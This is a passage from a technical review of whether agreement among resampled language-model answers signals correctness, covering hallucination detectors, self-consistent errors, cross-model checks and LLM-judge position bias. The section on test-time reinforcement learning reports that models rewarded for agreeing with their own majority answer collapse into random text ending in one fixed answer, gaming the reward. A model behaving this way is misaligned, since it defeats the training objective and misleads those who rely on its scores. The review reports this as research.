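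Kirsch and Gal (2022) criticised the result in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Their main objection is that the method is circular. Disagreement indicates the error rate only if the model is calibrated on the questions being tested, and checking that requires the correct answers, which would give the error rate anyway. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but think one can probably assume calibration for data similar to the training data.

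Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on pictures like those in training, and it was worse overall on pictures from another source. The theory is therefore least dependable in the cases where people most need a warning. Errors still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can be a good guide to which answers are less reliable even when it doesn't accurately measure how unreliable they are.

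They also point out that the equality can fail if only the top answer is calibrated. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first answer is calibrated because it is right on 60% of such questions, but the third is right on the other 40%. Two samples would disagree 54% of the time, while a single sample would be wrong 60% of the time.

Calibration varies widely in language models. OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated on SimpleQA, but there is no general reason to expect this. The proof also does not apply to a model that keeps repeating a misconception.

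### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding measured how well agreement predicts correctness, using work that 53 people had submitted for a graduate computer science course. Each person compared two models, or two ways of prompting one model, on the same questions and drew 50 samples per question with each. The samples cover 394 questions, some from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, and the rest from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

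Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 0 means no relationship, and values nearer 1 mean that right answers tend to have higher agreement. The correlation was positive but modest in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was mostly higher on AIME than on GPQA, as expected if wrong answers coincide less often with a thousand possible answers than with four.

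High agreement was a particularly poor guide for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three OpenAI models. In the table, which covers GPQA, high agreement means at least 80%. Each entry is one participant's 50 samples on one question. The last column is the likelihood ratio for high agreement, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Entries with high agreement | Majority right, all entries | Majority right, high agreement | Likelihood ratio |
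|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of its high-agreement entries, and high agreement barely changed the odds that an answer was right. Its agreement averaged 89%, but its majority answer was correct only 48% of the time, so its samples were very poorly calibrated. The errors were also stable across participants. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement on an answer while no more than 30% of the samples were correct.

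Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20 and left the error rate unchanged. This only requires predicting the result of the full vote, so it works equally well when the majority answer is wrong.

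The exact figures are not a reliable guide to current models. The GPT-4.1 version that Ding later retested dates from April 2025, and the main audit included no models trained to reason at length. In a smaller check on newer Claude models, with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 20% error rate at high agreement and a rank correlation of 0.74, so agreement was quite informative for Sonnet and much less so for Opus.

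The design has other weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. The answer key may be wrong for some GPQA questions, and a model that consistently gave the right answer to one of those would count as confidently wrong. Ding did rerun 48 questions with recorded model versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), while both models were right 48% of the time.

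### Easy questions and stable mistakes

Some of the link between agreement and accuracy exists because easy questions produce both. Mehta (2026) examined this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a study of agents, or models that take a series of actions with tools. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. Each question required combining facts from several documents, which the agents could search for and read.

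Mehta called a result consistent if the ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions. This measures agreement on how to find the answer, so the answers could still differ. Consistent results were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% for results with four or more sequences.

Mehta then controlled for difficulty, measured by the four models' average accuracy on each question. The link weakened for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, stayed fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was both consistent and correct on most questions. Even if difficulty explains the link, agreement can still be useful, because users often do not know which questions are hard. It adds much less once they know a question is hard.

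On the 36 hardest questions there were 61 consistent results, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were acceptable answers in different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 real errors, or 60% of the consistent results. A high error rate was partly to be expected, because Mehta defined hard questions as those with an average accuracy below 40%. With a more lenient scoring rule, consistent results on hard questions were still unreliable, but they were right more often than inconsistent ones for all four models.

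Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes, such as a bad first search, that put an agent on the wrong path and often recur in other runs. When the models answered only if all three runs agreed, three of them were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, 6 to 14 points better than a single run, but they left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point.

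The more consistent models also had a larger share of consistent errors. Consistently wrong results accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama's. As a model becomes more consistent, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to find by rerunning it.

Stable mistakes also occur in masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, ran four such models 20 times on each of 400 questions. For 84% of the 1,600 model-question pairs, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

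The study identified 78 stable wrong cases, and all 20 runs agreed in 77 of them. To qualify, an answer had to have at least 90% agreement and also settle early in the filling-in process, so 78 undercounts the wrong answers with high agreement. The totals imply about 580 wrong majority answers. Only 169 majority answers, right or wrong, had less than 90% agreement, so at least 410 of the wrong ones had 90% or more. That is at least 28% of the 1,431 answers with high agreement. Agreement still predicted correctness, with a rise of ten percentage points multiplying the odds of being right by about 1.4 after adjustment for model and benchmark.

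### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In all these studies the models' weights stayed fixed. Researchers have also used majority answers to train models, which changes what later agreement means.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more probable. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether an answer matches a known solution. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for known solutions in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). For each question, they sampled 64 answers, treated the most common one as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. They then updated the model and repeated the process with new samples.

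This worked well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems after training on those problems without their solutions. In other tests, single answers from the trained model were more accurate than majority votes from the original model, so the model had learned more than to repeat its old majority answers. On GPQA, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

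The success is puzzling because the majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME problems at the start of training. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose 6 of 32 answers share the same mistake, 2 are right and the other 24 are scattered errors. The method wrongly rewards the 6 and wrongly withholds a reward from the 2, but it correctly gives the other 24 nothing, so 75% of the rewards are correct. The model's answers on AIME were scattered in this way, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of them.

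Even when most rewards are correct, training can make wrong answers more common, because every rewarded answer is wrong whenever the majority is wrong. The model probably improves mainly by learning skills from questions where the majority was right and applying them to other questions. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others. The gains were smaller on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level of the MATH-500 benchmark and 17 on the hardest.

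Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in much the same way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using about 17,400 mathematics problems. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training used known solutions. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same point the reward, which measured only agreement with the majority answer, suddenly jumped, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

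A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. The reward does not favour correct answers over this fixed one. Correct answers earn more at first only because the original model tends to repeat them. Zuo and colleagues suggest that majority voting reduces this kind of reward exploitation, but Shafayat and colleagues found that majority voting does not prevent it. Their simplest remedy was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known solutions to decide when.

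Agreement can lose its value as evidence well before accuracy falls. Suppose a model has 90% agreement on questions it usually gets right and 40% on questions it usually gets wrong. If training raises both figures to 99%, a user can no longer tell the two kinds of question apart by their agreement, even if none of the majority answers has changed. Ordinary training may have a milder version of this effect. Ding suggests this as a possible reason for GPT-4.1's high agreement, though the audit did not test the cause.

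Better sampling can correct only some of the errors in majority answers used for training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most probable answer by chance, or that answer may itself be wrong. Their method makes training more cautious where the vote is sensitive to chance. They do not try to correct the second kind of error, because it generally cannot be identified without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such information by checking answers with tools. These checks can overturn a popular wrong answer before further training makes it more popular.

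## Detecting hallucinations by resampling

Developers also resample to estimate whether an answer is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or has no support. An application can then withhold a suspect answer, look up the fact or warn the user.

Chatbots mostly answer in prose, which makes agreement harder to count. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, but a program that compared the exact words would count them as three different answers. Detectors therefore use a language model to compare meanings, usually by testing for *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

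### Checking sentences against fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced an early detector, *SelfCheckGPT*. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature 0. For each passage, they sampled 20 more on the same subject at temperature 1, then scored each sentence of the original by how often the samples failed to support it.

They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with a sample. The most accurate was to show ChatGPT both and ask whether the sample supported the sentence. "No" counted as 1 and "yes" as 0, and the sentence's score was the average over the samples. If 15 of 20 samples supported a sentence, it scored 0.25.

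The method that required the least computation only counted words. It identified the word in each sentence that was rarest across the samples, since a name or date that appears in only one passage is probably wrong. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system, includes a similar module that also counts words with similar meanings.

People judged 27% of GPT-3's 1,908 sentences to be accurate. When Manakul and colleagues ranked the sentences by their scores, the average precision for finding the accurate ones was 67%, compared with 54% for a ranking by GPT-3's own token probabilities and 27% for a random order. The average score of a passage correlated with human ratings at 0.78. Four samples per passage were nearly as good as twenty, with a correlation of 0.76.

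Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86. Resampling therefore came fairly close to matching a check against an outside source, although GPT-3 invented so much that its errors may have been unusually easy to find.

### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known measure of agreement for free text. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the *semantic entropy* is

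$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is then

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Other groupings give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
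| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Entropy also rises when the other answers differ from one another, even if the leading answer keeps the same share. It isn't obvious that this makes the leading answer less likely to be right, since three matching answers are stronger evidence against it than three unrelated ones.

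This version of the formula needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, but the two performed about equally well.

They tested the measure on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic. For each question, they also sampled one answer at a low temperature and used the entropy of the other ten answers to predict whether that answer was right. They reported the results as *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

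Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a probe. The probe did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training examples.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random draw. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Their tests counted such errors anyway, so 0.79 probably understates how well the method finds arbitrary ones.

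Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a confident error that persists however the question is reworded. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors gave higher scores to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. Some of a detector's measured success may therefore come from answers the model had already marked as uncertain.

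Later researchers tried many other formulas for turning comparisons between samples into a score. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict errors from all the pairwise comparisons, to estimate how much better such a formula could get. The best existing formula for each model and dataset was almost as accurate as the network. The network only approximates the best accuracy possible from these comparisons, but the result suggests that further progress needs information from outside the model's own samples.

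Generating ten extra answers per question and comparing them takes a lot of computation, so other work has tried to reduce it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two less demanding alternatives that use probes, one to stand in for semantic entropy and one to check long texts. *Decoding Memories* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to run the sampling itself. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists heavy computation and hallucinations that recur in every sample as the weaknesses of resampling methods.

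### Splitting long texts into claims

Two biographies of the same person rarely agree completely, and a single sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Detectors for long texts therefore split the text into individual claims and score each by how well the resamples support it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A language model extracted 150 claims, 45 of them false. Regenerating each sentence did not work well, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a career. So for each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered every question three times, and the claim's score was the average entropy of the answers, counting the original claim as one of them.

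The method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's mistakes came from the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim.

Direct questions help with claims that samples leave out by chance. Suppose a chemist also played chess for her county, and only 5 of 20 sampled biographies mention it. Under SelfCheckGPT's most accurate method, the claim scores 0.75, the same as if the other 15 had contradicted it. Another SelfCheckGPT method measures contradiction, but it ignores the option "neither supports nor contradicts", so even a sample that doesn't mention chess counts as support or contradiction. Every answer to the question "What game did she play for her county?" has to address the claim.

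Vague claims, by contrast, tend to recur even when they are false. Almost any biography of a chemist, true or false, would support "She made important contributions to chemistry," so its recurrence is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

A vague answer can also hide a disagreement. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed their grouping rule and matched two answers if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "the 1950s" matches both "1953" and "1957". They compared each new answer only with the first member of a group. If "the 1950s" comes first, all three answers go into one group and the entropy is zero, although "1953" and "1957" contradict each other. If "1953" comes first, there are two groups and the entropy is 0.64.

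The model that compares meanings can also be too strict. When LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The model put these answers in different groups, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### A model that always reports high confidence

Resampling is most useful when a model gives no other sign that it might be wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found such a case in Apple's small on-device model for app developers. The model reported about 99% confidence in nearly every answer, right or wrong. A classifier trained on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging, was barely better than chance at separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

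They also compared several signals on trivia questions and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The last row shows agreement among five samples, and the other signals each need only one sample.

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Hedging and stated confidence combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
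| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Agreement was the only signal that worked on both tasks. It takes five times as much compute as a single answer, which matters on a phone, but it needs no access to the model's internals.

Pandey and colleagues then had the system decline to answer when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the unaided model gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the rule in place, the system gave 24 right and 5 wrong. Accuracy on the questions answered rose from 43% to 83%, but the system declined 72% of all questions, and the number of right answers fell by nearly half.

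The rule did even better on 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to under 3%. But declining was always correct on these questions, so a system that never answered would have scored 100%. The trivia result is therefore the fairer test. Made-up answers to such questions probably vary a lot, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday did.

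### Wrong answers that survive every resample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that resampling misses. They took a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and sampled 15 more at 0.5. If the original answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*. For example, when they asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, the model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears on many websites. In another case, it confused a full moon with a new moon.

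They counted these errors in nine models from two families, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. The table shows the TriviaQA results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
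| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow, while other errors become much rarer. On TriviaQA, though, the number of self-consistent errors rose steeply up to the 7B and 8B models, then fell by 26% for the largest Qwen model and 21% for the largest Llama. Other errors fell by more than half over the same range, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

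That share limits how much agreement can raise the odds that an answer is right, as the share of systematic errors did in the earlier formula. Unanimous agreement can multiply those odds by at most about 3 for Llama 3.1 70B and about 22 for Llama 3.2 1B. The larger model's answers are right more often to begin with, but a user learns less from resampling them.

The counts depend on the settings. At a temperature above 0.5, the samples would probably disagree on some of the unanimous errors. Drawing more samples would catch a few others, although the gains levelled off after about ten samples.

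Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models, none larger than 14B parameters. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which none was. Both had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models and the two sets of questions. The lower probe rows are for probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

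| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, same questions | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probes on two models, other questions | 0.92 | 0.83 |

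Semantic entropy could not detect self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no disagreement between samples. It even scored below chance (0.5), since right answers were not selected this way and sometimes varied a little. The other detectors' results are more informative. The model's token probabilities barely distinguished self-consistent errors from right answers, and its judgment of its own answers did only somewhat better. Probes on its activations also lost accuracy, but still ranked a right answer above a self-consistent error at least three times in four.

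Kim and colleagues used a different definition but reached a similar conclusion. Detectors performed poorly on confident errors that no rewording corrected, and signals from inside the model were more informative about these errors than signals from its output.

The models in Tan and colleagues' study did not reason at length before answering. Models that do may make more self-consistent errors, since their wrong answers coincide more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, on problems that weren't multiple-choice, turning on a model's reasoning mode cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of what it had been. In some cases, a high token probability for the answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on.

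### Bringing in a second model

A second model can reveal a self-consistent error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues measured how often two larger models shared the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B. On SciQ, Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer for 29% of these errors, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 16%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 14% and 5%.

Their remedy was to have a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined its score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ from a probe on the first model:

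$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

An equal weighting, with $\lambda = 0.5$, worked well with all the second models they tried. The last two rows of the detector table show the average improvement. The size of the improvement depended on the second model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA rose from 0.87 to 0.95, while with Llama 3.2 3B it reached only 0.88. Part of the gain probably comes from the larger model's ability to answer more of the questions correctly.

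The second model reads only one answer, which takes much less compute than sampling ten or twenty. But the method requires access to the activations of both models and examples of right and wrong answers to train on, so it does not suit closed models available only through a website or app.

Xue and colleagues' method needs only the text of the answers. They sampled ten answers from each of two models and measured how well one model's answers agreed with the other's. Combining this measure with the agreement among the first model's own answers improved hallucination detection on trivia and general-knowledge questions, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose by at most 0.07 to 0.1 on average, depending on the dataset.

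To save money, they consulted the second model only when the first model's answers were moderately consistent. This kept 95% of the improvement while using the second model on 72% to 87% of questions. But the rule accepts the most consistent answers without checking them against the second model, and these include self-consistent errors, which resampling the first model can't detect.

Comparing answers from different models may be most useful when one model's samples agree. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that in such cases different models disagreed more on the model's wrong answers than on its right ones. They measured how much less similar answers were between models than within one model, and added this to the usual measure of disagreement among samples. In tests with five models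 of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers, the combined measure worked better than the usual one alone for ranking answers and for deciding which to withhold.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that needs no extra samples. A second model reads the answer, and its token probabilities are used to score how improbable the answer is. Unusual phrasing may make an ordinary claim score as improbable. Manakul and colleagues tried a similar check in 2023, using LLaMA's token probabilities on text by GPT-3. It worked much worse than using GPT-3's own probabilities, which they attributed to differences in how the two models write.

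All these methods depend on different models making different mistakes, but Ding found that models often make the same ones. In a small check on 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. If their wrong choices had been unrelated, we would expect about five matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance.

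These overlaps aren't directly comparable to Tan and colleagues' much lower 5% to 29%, because Ding includes only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also include those that the second model got right. Wrong answers also match more easily on GPQA, with its four options per question.

Someone using a second model needs to know how often two models are wrong when they agree. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong, so the error rate when they agreed was between 21% and 45%. A few of these answers may be counted wrong only because of mistakes in the answer key, since on one question all four models chose D and the key has B.

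## Rewording the question and repeating the judgment

Changing the question, like consulting a second model, can catch an error that recurs in every resample. Shuffling the options can expose a preference for one position, a paraphrase may remove a phrase that the model misread, and a translation may remove an association that exists only in English. These changes usually won't reveal a misconception stored in the model's weights.

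Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers more than resampling the same prompt does. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examines experiments that alter medical cases to see whether a model's answers change. In 14 of 24 combinations of alteration, task and model, the answers changed more than resampling could explain. But in 12 of those 14, the change was no larger than the change from paraphrasing the case. Most of the apparent effects were therefore ordinary sensitivity to wording, and a researcher who only resampled the original prompt would have missed this.

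*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts of multiple-choice tests and compared the results with the output of detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. The detectors tracked whether an answer stayed the same across prompts, not whether it was correct. They can find errors that depend on wording, but they tend to miss misconceptions, which the model repeats when the wording changes.

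### A contradiction proves an error

Suppose a model says that a bond's price will rise and then, when the user rephrases the question, that it will fall. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct one. If the model says "rise" both times, both answers may be right or both may be wrong.

This sets a lower limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a user asks every question in two versions, and the model contradicts itself on a share $d$ of them. Each contradiction contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so

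$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

If a model is asked two versions of each question and contradicts itself on 20% of the questions, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. There is no upper limit, because a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time. Asking more versions can raise the lower limit, since four different answers to four versions of a question include at least three mistakes.

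The argument works only if all versions of the question have the same meaning. A careless paraphrase can change the meaning, and then two different answers may both be right.

### Ten changes to a finance question

A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong, but a repeated answer may still be more likely to be right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how much a contradiction or a repeated answer should change a user's confidence. Despite the title, the models in their experiment answer questions rather than judge anything.

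They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Two contain questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, one contains questions for the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, and the fourth, FinQA, contains questions that a model must answer by calculating figures from financial tables. For each kind of change, one model wrote three variants of a question and another checked them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and the variants.

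The researchers scored the $n$ answers in each set with the entropy $H$ used in semantic entropy, rescaled so that 1 means complete agreement:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

They called an answer consistent if its set scored at least 0.8. With four answers, a single dissent lowers the score to 0.59, so on the multiple-choice questions "consistent" means that all four answers matched. The 23,170 observations fell into these groups:

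| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 66% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 91% |

About 92.5% of right answers were consistent, and so were 60.2% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for consistency is therefore

$$\frac{19{,}579/21{,}156}{1{,}213/2{,}014} = \frac{0.925}{0.602} \approx 1.5$$

Inconsistency counts against an answer much more strongly:

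$$\frac{801/2{,}014}{1{,}577/21{,}156} = \frac{0.398}{0.0745} \approx 5.3$$

Agreement was usual for both right and wrong answers, so it is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement was rare among right answers and fairly common among wrong ones.

Most of the 94% accuracy among consistent answers comes from the base rate. The models were right 91% of the time overall, which is odds of 10.5 to 1. Consistency raised those odds to about 16 to 1, a ratio of about 1.5. If the same ratio held for questions that a model gets right half the time, a consistent answer would be right only 61% of the time. Because the base rate was so high, even inconsistent answers were more likely to be right than wrong, with odds of about 2 to 1.

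A company that accepted only consistent answers would reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. It would reject about 10% of all answers, and the answers it accepted would still include 60% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across every variant, and that the share of consistent errors barely changed when they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 1. Both results depend heavily on the scoring. On multiple-choice questions, every threshold above 0.6 requires four matching answers, so raising it further has no effect. The 942 identical errors equal the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice datasets. The other 271 consistent errors equal the number from FinQA, where the program probably counted differently written figures as different answers.

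The next table shows the share of observations that were consistent and wrong for each kind of change.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Options in a new order | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| New labels, such as X, Y and Z for A, B and C | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Wrong options reworded | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Question paraphrased | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Question in Spanish, French or German | 4.3% | 4.0% |
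| Symmetric conditions swapped | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| True background information added | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Irrelevant text added | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Different instructions for reasoning | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Question negated | 0.2% | 6.3% |

No change exposed all the errors, and even translation left about 4% of observations consistently wrong. The table can't be used to rank the changes, because they did not all apply to the same questions. The row for irrelevant text, for example, probably covers only FinQA, where consistent errors made up the largest share of observations. Negation differs from the other changes because it reverses the question, so the right answer should change. It accounts for only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors, so leaving it out would hardly affect the ratios.

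On the first CFA level, 48% of errors were consistent, compared with 58% on the second, 60% on the CMT exam and 83% on FinQA. The FinQA figure is surprising, because wrong answers should coincide less often when a model can give any number. But a model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table may do so every time. A mistake in the answer key would also produce consistent errors, since a model that gave the right answer every time would be marked wrong every time.

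The 23,170 observations come from about 800 questions, each appearing about 29 times on average, so the ratios are less certain than they would be if the observations were independent. They also cover only two strong models and one subject. However, Ding's audit of resampled answers found likelihood ratios between 1.2 and 1.9 for high agreement, so a ratio of 1.5 is not unusual.

### Asking a judge in both orders

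Developers often use a language model as a *judge*, which reads a question and two responses and decides which is better. They use these verdicts to rank models and sometimes as rewards in training. They test a verdict by showing the judge the same pair in the opposite order. The judge passes if it picks the same response both times, and fails if it picks whichever response comes first.

Resampling cannot reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), the best result among the judges checked for this. It also had the strongest position bias. It favoured one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders would choose each position half the time.

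Position bias also varies with the task. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found only a slight bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare summaries of news articles and found 908 comparisons in which the model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times.

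Repeating a judgment many times makes the majority verdict stable, but that verdict may still depend on the wording of the instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and it took about 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote result 95% of the time. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for typical pairs.

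### Stable verdicts that people disagree with

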